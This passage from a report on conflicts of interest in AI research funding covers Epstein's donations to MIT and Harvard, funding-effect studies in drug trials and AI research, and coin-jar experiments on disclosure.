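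MIT has a large income from many sources, so it doesn't depend on donors in the way that Epoch or MIRI does. But the scandal over Epstein's gifts is the best documented one involving a donor to AI research, because MIT hired lawyers to go through its emails and published their findings.

### Ten gifts worth $850,000

*Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) lists ten gifts from Epstein between 2002 and 2017, with their dates and purposes. Three partners at the law firm Goodwin Procter wrote the report.

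| Date | Amount | Whose work it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $100,000 | Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI |
| June and December 2012 | $100,000 in two payments | Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering and physics |
| May 2013 | $100,000 | Media Lab, at the discretion of its director, Joi Ito |
| November 2013 to September 2014 | $300,000 in three payments | Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the Media Lab |
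| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 in two payments | Neri Oxman, a professor at the Media Lab |
| June 2017 | $125,000 | Seth Lloyd |

Epstein's gifts for Minsky and Bach make up $400,000, or 47% of the total. All but Minsky's came after Epstein's conviction, and those nine gifts were worth $750,000 over six years. MIT raised more than $600 million from donors in the 2019 financial year alone and could easily have done without the money. But the Media Lab hired Bach, whom Epstein had introduced to Ito, largely because Epstein was subsidising the cost.

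Epstein used the 2012 gifts to find out whether MIT would take his money after other universities had refused it. He wrote to Lloyd that he would send two payments "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd, who had visited Epstein during his sentence, gave MIT's staff only the name of Epstein's assistant. The assistant named Epstein a week later, but the staff member handling the gift didn't know who he was. MIT's fundraising office found his criminal record that November and noted it in the donor database. Nobody told senior management, and the second payment arrived in December.

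### Why MIT made the gifts anonymous

Ito met Epstein in February 2013. Within weeks, a Media Lab employee had warned Ito that the Lab might not want to work with Epstein, and had sent him Epstein's Wikipedia page, which described the conviction. Epstein's $100,000 cheque in May brought the matter to three vice presidents: Jeffrey Newton (fundraising), Gregory Morgan (general counsel) and Israel Ruiz (treasurer).

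Newton at first planned to return the money. Ito objected and, by Newton's account, suggested that Epstein could swap donations with someone else's foundation to hide the money's source. The three officials agreed on a compromise in June. MIT would keep the gift and accept further gifts if they were fairly small and unrestricted, MIT recorded them as anonymous, and Epstein didn't publicise them.

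The officials wanted to protect MIT's reputation and to prevent reputation laundering, in which a disgraced person uses gifts to be seen with respected people and institutions. Donors often ask for anonymity, but nobody the investigators interviewed could remember another case in which MIT had imposed it.

The conditions were loose in practice. Three of the later gifts supported one named researcher, Bach, which is hard to reconcile with "unrestricted". By December 2014 Ruiz was willing to accept sums of up to $10 million, although Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at a time. In 2017 Morgan explained that a gift was too large if a reasonable person might doubt the recipient's ability to exercise independent judgment. This is a sensible test for an institutional conflict of interest, but it doesn't address whether to take money from a sex offender at all.

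Ito also had a personal conflict of interest. Epstein invested $1.25 million in Ito's private ventures ($250,000 in a company and $1 million in a fund), more than twice what he gave the Media Lab. In January 2018 Ito asked Epstein to put at least $5 million into another fund, and that September Ito sought MIT's approval for a $500,000 donation from him. Neither the investment nor the donation went ahead. MIT was relying on the advice of someone who wanted the same donor's money for his own ventures, though Ito may have believed that the donations were good for the Lab.

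### What the investigators could not settle

Braceras and his colleagues had strong evidence about who approved the gifts. They interviewed 59 people, collected more than 610,000 emails and other documents, and hired forensic specialists to examine the donor database. They concluded that the three vice presidents had acted in good faith and broken no law or MIT policy, but had made serious errors of judgment. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, although a committee had considered drafts in 2012, 2013 and 2014 without agreeing on one.

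The evidence about MIT's president, Rafael Reif, is less clear. He signed a thank-you letter to Epstein in August 2012, one of about 500 such letters he signed each year. Ruiz recalled raising Epstein at a meeting of senior managers in January 2015, but there is no record of it in the notes and most of the others couldn't remember it. Reif wrote "Epstein – Joi Ito" on an agenda that April and could not later say why. In an August 2019 email, he wrote that he remembered "the STM conversations" (talks at senior team meetings), but that his memory was probably faulty. Braceras and colleagues found that he had no role in approving the gifts and didn't know at the time that MIT was taking money from a sex offender. They thought any discussion must have been too brief to convey what Epstein had done.

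The investigators also had little access to private email accounts, text messages and deleted emails. Bach declined an interview, as did two students who had met Epstein on campus. A second law firm reviewed the evidence and agreed with the findings, but MIT's governing board had hired both firms. MIT asked the investigators only about donations, visits and what its leaders knew, so the report is not evidence on whether Epstein's money changed anyone's research.

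### Who left, and what happened to the rules

In August 2019, Ito published *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*. He promised to raise money for groups that support survivors of trafficking, matching the amount the Lab had received from Epstein, and to return the money Epstein had invested. He resigned on 7 September, after The New Yorker reported on efforts to conceal the donations.

The investigators found that MIT's database had never listed Epstein as "disqualified", and that the label, which sounds like a ban, only marks past donors who have stopped giving. Physics World's *MIT Media Lab boss quits over Jeffrey Epstein links* had repeated The New Yorker's claim that he was listed that way.

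Ethan Zuckerman, who ran the Lab's Center for Civic Media, urged Ito in 2013 to break with Epstein and announced in August 2019 that he would leave the Lab. According to *In Epstein's Wake* (Rayne, 2019), he wrote that it was hard to do his group's social justice work there "with a straight face". The researcher J. Nathan Matias also left. MIT News reported that MIT put Lloyd on paid leave when the report came out.

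In 2015 MIT moved gift acceptance from the head of fundraising to the treasurer's office, partly because a fundraiser has a conflict of interest in deciding which gifts to refuse. Staff acted on Epstein's gifts before MIT's leaders did. In February 2019 Media Lab employees began returning $25,000 of his money without asking Ito, and the next month MIT's gift office confirmed that it would take no more from him. When investigators delivered their report in January 2020, MIT still had no formal policy on controversial donors. The investigators said any new policy must consider the harm to victims of sexual assault on campus as well as the risk to MIT's reputation.

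### Harvard refused the money but allowed the visits

Harvard received far more from Epstein than MIT did, about $9.2 million, but all of it before his conviction. The largest gift, $6.5 million in 2003, helped to start a programme on the mathematics of evolution. Harvard's president, Drew Faust, decided in 2008 to take no more, and in 2013 a dean turned down a faculty request to reconsider. The findings appear in a letter from Harvard's general counsel, which Faust's successor, Bacow, sent to the university in *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein's Connections to Harvard*.

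Although Harvard refused his money, Epstein visited its evolution programme's offices more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018 to talk to prominent academics, compared with at least nine visits to MIT. He also introduced Harvard researchers to other donors. Harvard had no rule against the visits or the introductions, and the review recommended that it define what refusing a donor's money means for the rest of the relationship.

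Knowing about Harvard's refusal could also have helped MIT. Ito had defended the May 2013 gift by pointing to Epstein's gifts to Harvard. That November, a contact told him that Harvard would not let one of its professors take Epstein's money, and there is no evidence that he passed this on. If organisations don't tell each other about refusals, a donor turned away by one can try another, as Epstein did.

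### What the files released in 2026 add

On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released many more records from its investigations of Epstein (Tucker, Sisak and Durkin Richer, 2026, *Latest Epstein files detail contact with Howard Lutnick, Steve Bannon*). Appearing in these files is not evidence that a scientist took part in his crimes. Dozens of researchers kept in touch with him, and many now say they wanted funding, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Republic.

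*Deutscher KI-Forscher machte dank Epstein Karriere*, a report on the files by Halbe and Laufer for the German broadcaster ZDF, found that Epstein apparently provided Bach with more than $1 million between 2013 and 2019. If that includes the $300,000 in MIT's report, about 70% of it never appeared in MIT's accounts. Halbe and Laufer describe Bach as effectively dependent on Epstein, who sent money after repeated requests. Bach confirmed that Epstein had paid for his family's stay in Boston. He said the money came without conditions and did not influence his research, and that he saw no sign of illegal activity.

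Bach's case shows that MIT could count gifts that passed through its own accounts, but not money a donor paid directly to a researcher. Lloyd had also put a $60,000 gift from Epstein into his own bank account in 2005 or 2006 without telling MIT. To learn about its staff's conflicts of interest, an AI laboratory has to ask them about personal support as well as grants.

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, received money from Epstein on and off for nearly two decades, according to the Vashon-Maury Island Beachcomber's *Islander bankrolled by Epstein on and off for nearly two decades* (2026). He says that he knew nothing of Epstein's crimes and regrets the relationship, and that he was "a small part" of Epstein's campaign to "wash his reputation". He said this after heavy criticism, but his description of the campaign fits with how Epstein advertised his gifts.

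The Edge Foundation, which brought scientists and technologists together, is closer in size to a small AI nonprofit than MIT is. Epstein gave it more than $638,000 between 2001 and 2015 and was its only donor in some years, according to Fanpage.it's *Il virus Epstein*. Refusing his money would have cost Edge a much larger share of its income than it would have cost MIT.

### Lessig's argument for anonymity

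The day after Ito resigned, his friend Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, published an essay explaining his support for Ito. Lessig argued that a criminal who gives under his own name gains respectability, but gains nothing if the university keeps his gift anonymous, and the research benefits either way. Critics had treated the secrecy as a sign of guilt, but Lessig wrote, "I see it as exactly the opposite" (Köver and Fanta, *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig*).

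In *LESSIG v NYT*, Lessig summarises his view of Epstein's donations to MIT as "it was a mistake to take" the money, "even if anonymous". The Harvard Crimson reported that he sued The New York Times over an article that he said presented him as defending secret donations from Epstein.

The Media Lab's co-founder Nicholas Negroponte held that turning bad people's money into creative research was a good thing, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by The Ethics Centre, summed up the reasoning by asking whether you would rather Epstein had $5 million or a scientist did. This comparison leaves out what the scientist may have to do to get the next $5 million.

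Epstein used his gifts to MIT to improve his reputation, even though they were anonymous. His websites listed the Media Lab among recipients of his money, and a 2014 press release called him an "MIT Financier" and credited him with a children's coding project he had not funded. MIT complained but went on accepting his donations. He also gained respectability in private by spending afternoons on campus with leading scientists, which probably mattered more to him than having his name on a list of donors.

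Secrecy kept people who might have objected from learning about the gifts. Newton wrote to Ito that only the two of them and the official who recorded gifts would know about one of them. In 2016 the chairman of MIT's board, Robert Millard, asked for the university's files on Epstein because Ito wanted help raising money from Epstein. The employee who checked the database found the word "anonymous" and no record of past gifts, and there is no evidence that anyone told Millard about them. When a Reuters reporter asked in 2015 about Epstein's links with MIT, the Media Lab denied Epstein's false claims but didn't mention his donations.

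A defender of Lessig's argument could say that MIT merely applied it badly. A stricter arrangement would tell the whole board, ban the donor from campus and end the first time he advertised a gift. That would answer most of these objections, but few donors seeking respectability would accept it, and a fundraiser hoping for millions would be tempted to relax it. In 2016 Ito was pitching Epstein a $12 million fellowship programme, which would have been difficult without meeting him.

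Secrecy is also unlikely to last. In 2017, Morgan advised colleagues to "assume that eventually everything becomes public". An organisation that follows this advice should accept only gifts it would be willing to defend openly, so it has little reason to make them anonymous. Lessig later wrote, in Clickbait Defamation's *A flash of anger*, that he had not expected the gifts to stay completely secret, and that he should have considered what MIT would be like for victims of abuse if they found out. The philosopher Kate Manne had criticised his essay for not mentioning the girls Epstein abused.

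Some donors request anonymity themselves. MIRI's anonymous cryptocurrency investors, for example, may want to avoid thieves. But a reader who sees "anonymous" on a donor list can't tell whether the donor wanted privacy or the organisation was embarrassed by the donor.

### When a scandal comes to light

Minsky received his $100,000 in 2002, four years before Epstein's first arrest, and nobody has shown that MIT had reason to refuse the gift. Harvard was in the same position when it accepted its $6.5 million. After the 2006 arrest, Harvard decided to keep the money, citing the research it paid for, according to WGBH's *Harvard, MIT and Epstein's Dirty Money* (2019). In 2020 it gave the unspent $200,937 to two charities for victims of trafficking and sexual assault.

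An organisation that knows of a donor's scandal before a gift can refuse it, while one that learns afterwards may already have spent the money. If it knows and accepts, it is responsible for that choice and has to consider what else the donor may want. Epstein gave to charity before his conviction, but afterwards he also had a reputation to repair.

Neither university's review found that Epstein's gifts came from stolen funds, so, unlike with FTX's grants, there was no obvious owner to repay. Giving an equal sum to victims' charities, as Ito promised, is a reasonable way to make amends, but such donations are voluntary, and the amount given can be much smaller than what the organisation received.

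Sometimes new facts about a donor emerge while the gifts continue. In January 2015 the press widely reported a woman's allegation that Epstein had forced her as a minor to have sex with Prince Andrew and others. Ruiz had second thoughts that winter, but MIT approved another gift in October and was still applying its 2013 compromise three years later. An organisation with a controversial donor needs to reconsider its approval when the facts change.

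Donor checks are much better at finding a public scandal than a hidden one. Effective Ventures doubts that even its stricter vetting would have caught Bankman-Fried. At MIT, an employee found the scandal online two days after Ito asked about Epstein, before the Media Lab had received any of Epstein's money.

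## Studies of whether a funder changes what research says

To test whether funders change findings, researchers usually gather many studies of the same subject and compare those paid for by an interested party with the rest. If the interested party's studies more often reach conclusions that suit the funder, the difference is called a funding effect. Most of this work concerns companies, and the strongest concerns drug companies. Grant databases and lawsuits rarely contain evidence on the question, and MIT's investigators did not look into whether Epstein's money had changed anybody's findings.

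### What happens when manufacturers pay for drug trials

Drug trials are well suited to comparison by funder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports name their funders and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They found 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that had compared manufacturers' trials of drugs and medical devices with trials that had other sponsors.

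| Manufacturers' trials compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27% more common in manufacturers' trials. If 60 of every 100 other trials favoured the treatment, about 76 of every 100 manufacturers' trials would. The evidence on harms is too limited to tell whether there is a difference.

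The reviewers concluded that the gap reflected a real bias, and their senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence "definitive", according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The review itself graded the evidence less strongly, as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Part of the gap could be innocent, since a company is unlikely to pay for a large trial unless early tests look promising.

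Differences in trial quality, as usually measured, did not explain the gap. Manufacturers' trials were no worse than others in how they randomised patients or followed them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). An outsider who finds nothing wrong with a study's methods therefore hasn't ruled out a funding effect.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are more likely than others to have succeeded, so neither figure is typical of medicine as a whole.

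### How a sponsor can get a good result without cheating

A company with a new painkiller can test it against a placebo or against a low dose of a rival's drug. The result may be accurate, but it won't help a doctor decide which painkiller to prescribe.

Selective publication can also mislead readers without any false data. If a company runs 20 trials of a drug that does nothing, about one will appear to show an effect by chance under the usual standard of statistical significance, and the company can publish only that one. The Cochrane review found no difference between manufacturers and other sponsors in selective reporting within published trials, but that comparison doesn't cover trials that were never published.

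Sponsors can also influence how a paper describes its results. A paper might report a small benefit and a few side effects, then call the drug "effective and well tolerated" in its last paragraph. The final row of the table is evidence of this, since conclusions matched results less often in manufacturers' trials.

The choice of statistical rules matters too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, Facebook's parent company. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) Joint studies with academics on the 2020 American election used a stricter rule that adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. One found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among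 people who left the platform. Its p-value was 0.015 before the adjustment and 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, though it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study. Adjusting for many outcomes is good practice and each choice is defensible by itself, but together they set a looser standard for a benefit than for a possible harm.

### What researchers have counted in AI

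In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined the web pages and CVs of 267 computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%), too close to 52% to suggest that companies had singled out ethicists.

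When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethicists had a financial tie. This makes influence hard to study, because testing whether company money changes what ethicists write requires a comparison group without such ties, and this sample had only one such ethicist. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim to have shown an effect on findings, and they warned that the four elite universities they sampled may not be typical.

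Later studies are much larger. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28% of 58,687 papers on language technology had at least one author who worked for a company, rising to more than one in three in 2024. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with no declared funding.

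These studies show how much company money there is and how much attention the work gets, but not whether the money affects conclusions. They also don't identify conflicts of interest that arise from philanthropic funding. Bosten and Kleinberg treat a nonprofit employer as free of conflict, and Gnewuch and colleagues put nonprofit funders in the same category as governments. A laboratory funded entirely by one donor would therefore look independent in both studies.

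Research on social media comes closer to measuring content. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% mentioned one. Even among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Their definition of a tie is broad, covering joint papers with company employees as well as grants. But they probably missed many grants, because a check of journal editors' CVs showed that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which companies funded those editors. A study that relies on acknowledgements, like the one by Gnewuch and colleagues, may therefore badly undercount funding.

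Company ties were more common than expected in papers about people sharing misinformation, and rarer in papers about how the platforms themselves work. A social media company would presumably prefer research on its users' mistakes to research on its own design. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the papers' topics, not their findings, and say they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose researchers whose priorities already suited them.

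### Studies of donors, universities and think tanks

Funding effects are harder to test for in philanthropy because a foundation has no product that a study can favour. Researchers have to decide what the donor wanted and then test whether the text favours it.

*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* examined conservative think tanks that dispute climate science. It used software to sort their claims by type, then compared the claims with the share of each think tank's money that came from ten well-connected donors. It also covered Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, which pass on money without revealing who gave it. Gaps in the funding data left only 14 observations. A sample this small can show at most a correlation between funding and claims, which would appear whether donors had changed the think tanks' views or already liked them.

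Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp of Columbia University studied whether corporate funding was related to what university energy centres wrote. They analysed over a million sentences from 26 centres, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* reports that centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres that depended less on such funding wrote more favourably about renewable energy.

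Bordoff and Heal (2025), two of their colleagues at Columbia, dispute this in *Comments on Almond et al*. They argue that the software could not measure an author's attitude to gas or renewables at all. The objection is serious because a sentence such as "gas supplies recovered strongly" sounds positive but expresses no opinion about whether gas is a good fuel. Bordoff and Heal were writing for an energy centre of the kind the study had criticised, so they have a conflict of interest too, but readers can check their objection without trusting them.

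Interviews can pick up things that software can't, such as a topic an analyst decided to avoid. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas combined interviews with financial records to study think tanks that work on nuclear weapons. According to Responsible Statecraft, they concluded that the most generous funders strongly influence which questions get asked. But these funders were weapons contractors and governments with nuclear strategies to defend, so they resemble drug companies more than they do Moskovitz or Tallinn.

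Escobar Salce's *The Battle of Ideas* (2021) reports that donations supply as much as 30% of research funding at elite American universities, and that a few donors provide much of it. Epoch AI depends on Coefficient Giving for a much larger share of its funding.

### Choosing a field's questions

A donor who never sees a draft can still shape a field by deciding which questions to pay for. Researchers who need salaries propose projects on those questions. Their students learn the same methods, and some later advise funders or review other people's work. After ten years there may be plenty of evidence on the donor's questions and very little on others, and a government that consults the research will find the same imbalance.

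The tobacco industry's research council deliberately spent most of its money on subjects other than the effects of smoking on health, as Abdalla and Abdalla recount. Much of the research was good, and the industry cited it in court as proof of its social responsibility. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but the research draws attention away from sugar.

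There is some evidence of donors choosing researchers in AI. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reporting by The Intercept that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund, and asked Joi Ito about one professor. This does not show that the foundation's choices served Google or that any grant changed anyone's work.

Critics of AI safety philanthropy make a similar argument about donors who fear a catastrophe and pay for research on catastrophes. The grant records show that a few donors supplied most of the money, but these donors dominate only a small part of AI research. Companies spend far more on making AI more capable, and roughly half the conference papers that Gnewuch and colleagues studied had some public or nonprofit funding. A donor who pays for a question that almost nobody else will fund may be correcting an imbalance. The criticism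 is more convincing within AI safety, where a researcher who thinks the main donors have misjudged the problem has few other places to apply for funding.

### Whether donors change minds or pick allies

A donor can reply that the researchers already believed what they now write. By this argument, a researcher who worried about AI before anyone paid her to did not change her opinion for money, and it would be strange for a donor to fund people whose plans seemed misguided.

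*Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, argues that industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual researcher. Their main example, as described by Zócalo Public Square, is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Researchers began testing these drugs in the 1970s because irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks. Some measured whether a drug steadied the heartbeat, while others studied whether patients lived longer. A company could fund researchers who used the first approach, which made its drugs look good, without interfering in their work. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

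A donor can change the balance of a field's findings without changing any researcher's mind or methods. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 50 whose methods tend to find that AI is dangerous and 50 whose methods tend to find that it isn't, and each publishes one paper a year. A donor then gives 20 researchers in the first group enough money to publish five papers a year each. That group now produces 130 papers a year while the other still produces 50, so the share of papers reporting danger rises from 50% to 72%.

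Holman and Bruner also warn that independent funding, the obvious remedy, can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. A funder that rewards good publication records will presumably favour people whose records an earlier donor helped build. A new AI safety foundation that asks for a track record could unintentionally reinforce Coefficient's choices in the same way.

The remedy depends on which process is at work. If money changes what researchers conclude, the organisation needs protections such as editorial independence. If donors are choosing people who already agree with them, such protections won't help, and the field needs funders who disagree with one another.

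Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing authors' work before and after they join a company, and the same approach would work for grants. A study could collect papers from the several years before and after a donor's decision, by grant recipients and by applicants the donor narrowly turned down. Readers who didn't know who had received the money would judge whether each paper concluded that AI posed a grave danger. The table gives invented results for two extreme cases.

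| | Funded, before | Funded, after | Turned down, before | Turned down, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor picks people who already agree | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Donor changes what people conclude | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The study would need rejected applicants for comparison, because an event such as the release of ChatGPT could change everybody's views at once. Coefficient would be difficult to study this way because it approaches most of its grantees and so has relatively few rejected applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications and would be a better subject if it opened its records. Even then, some researchers might have slanted their work before they applied, to improve their chances, and this would look like sincere agreement in the study.

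FTX's collapse offers another way to study donor influence, because its grantees lost a donor for reasons unrelated to their research. If they had been tailoring their conclusions to Bankman-Fried's views, their later papers might have drifted away from those views. But ChatGPT appeared soon afterwards, and many grantees turned to other donors with similar opinions, so a lack of drift would be weak evidence that FTX's money had not influenced their conclusions.

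### Why drug companies are a poor guide to philanthropists

The Cochrane review compares manufacturers with all other sponsors, including charities and foundations. Philanthropic money is therefore part of the baseline for measuring bias. The review does not estimate how much a donor with nothing to sell might bias research, so applying its figure of 1.27 to Coefficient's grantees would be a mistake.

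Drug companies also have more control over the research they fund. A manufacturer often designs the trial, supplies the drug and employs the statisticians, while a foundation that gives general support usually does none of this. A successful trial may also be worth billions of dollars to the company, whereas a donor with nothing to sell would gain no money from a false alarm about AI.

However, a donor can be as attached to an idea as a company is to a product. Someone who has spent ten years and much of a fortune warning about AI might find it painful to learn that the danger was small. Researchers who depend on that person may also have no other source of funding, whereas a trial specialist can often work for several companies. Donors without a product probably affect individual results less than drug companies do, but quite possibly have more effect on what a small field studies. This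 judgment is based on the incentives, and the studies above do not test it.

The drug evidence is more relevant to an evaluator whose donors hold shares in an AI company.

### A test for AI evaluators

A direct test would compare evaluators' verdicts on companies in which their donors own shares with their verdicts on other companies. Researchers would collect published safety reviews and remove the names. They would then ask several readers to rate each review as favourable or unfavourable, and only afterwards look up which donors owned shares in which company.

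If an evaluator's donors own AI shares, simply comparing its reviews of different companies could mislead, because one company may really be safer than another. A second evaluator, whose donors own no AI shares, could help by assessing the same companies. Suppose the first evaluator is favourable to Anthropic in 80% of its reviews and to OpenAI in 50%, while the second evaluator's figures are 70% and 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points for the first evaluator and 20 for the second, so only the 10-point difference might be due to the donors.

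Reviews can also be hard to classify. In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that was favourable. Because of donor-advised funds and unlisted shareholdings, a study would also put some evaluators in the wrong group, which would tend to hide any real difference between the groups.

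The biggest obstacle is the small number of reviews. Suppose there are ten reviews in each group, and the true rates of favourable verdicts are 50% without donor exposure and 80% with it. The study would have only about a 30% chance of detecting this very large bias at the usual 5% significance level, according to a standard approximation. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with such small samples, would detect it only about 13% of the time. Even if the verdicts matched the true rates exactly, with five of ten favourable in one group and eight of ten in the other, a gap that large would arise by chance about 35% of the time if donors made no difference.

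A study would need about 39 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias, and somewhat more with the exact test. The design with a second evaluator has four groups and would need roughly twice as many reviews in each. Ten reviews by the same staff also contain less information than ten by different organisations, because one team's habits affect all of its reviews. A null result from a small study would therefore be very weak evidence that an evaluator is unbiased.

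A positive result from a small study would also be unreliable. With ten reviews per group, the exact test requires a gap of at least 50 percentage points, so any study that detected the 30-point bias would exaggerate it. Nutrition research has had a similar problem. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a study of reviews about artificial sweeteners and weight, found favourable results in three of four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry and one of ten with government or nonprofit funding. Favourable results were therefore 7.5 times as common with industry funding, but the confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 52.37, a range that includes both trivial and enormous effects.

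Evaluators could make the test more useful by scoring companies on a shared numerical scale, which gives more information than a favourable or unfavourable verdict. They could also have two organisations with different donors review the same evidence separately. Comparing the two scores for each company would measure how far the organisations differed, without differences between companies affecting the result.

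## Experiments and surveys on disclosure, tainted gifts and trust

Even if donors never change a finding, people may trust it less once they know who funded it. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested this by telling some people about a conflict of interest and not telling others. Participants are assigned at random, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the information caused it. After FTX collapsed, pollsters asked people about a real donor and scandal, but they had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news, which makes it harder to say what FTX caused.

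### Coin jars and house prices

The best-known experiment on disclosure used jars of coins. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when listeners knew of the conflict, and that listeners did not discount the advice enough. The details are in Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed how much money a jar held, and the rest were advisers. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess.

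In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two they earned more when the guess was too high, so they had a reason to exaggerate. One of those two groups disclosed this incentive to the estimators, in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion. The table gives the averages.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
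|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict strayed further from the advice, by an average of $7.64 instead of $5.17, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The $2.47 difference was also smaller than the $4 by which the advice had risen.

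Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects listeners to discount what she says may exaggerate more to compensate, which he calls strategic exaggeration. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies of both.

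A flaw in the coin experiment is that students tended to underestimate the value of the coins, which averaged $18.16 per jar. The average guess after disclosure was therefore almost exactly right, and errors grew because individual guesses were more scattered. An estimator who sensibly discounted an inflated suggestion could end up further from the truth. The drop in estimators' earnings also just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.052).

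Cain and his colleagues designed a second experiment to avoid this problem. The 261 participants were either advisers or estimators, and the estimators estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers had tax valuations and recent local prices that estimators lacked. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, so an adviser could lose the estimator's trust. Advisers also had to write out the disclosure by hand.

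Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they disclosed it. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, by about $25,600 instead of $11,200, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Estimators who were told of the conflict earned $0.87 a round, over a third less than the $1.37 earned by those who were not.

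In both experiments, learning the true values from earlier rounds did not help estimators, although a few rounds may be too little practice. Explicit warnings may not help much either. Cain also describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person who wanted their answer to be artificially high, and others that the person wanted it artificially low. Their answers still shifted toward the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

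### How far the coin jars apply to evaluators

Other laboratories have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Correcting for a doctor who may be slightly biased without knowing it is much harder than ignoring a known liar. Cain was defending his own earlier results, but this is a good point.

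In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI evaluators don't compete enough for the second conclusion to apply. Only a few organisations have ever had access to an unreleased model, so a government that distrusts METR's report on such a model often can't get a second opinion.

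The advisers in these experiments were anonymous students who would probably never meet their listeners again. An evaluator's staff publish under their organisation's name and describe their methods, so they have more to lose by exaggerating. Moral licensing is probably a smaller danger for them than for the students.

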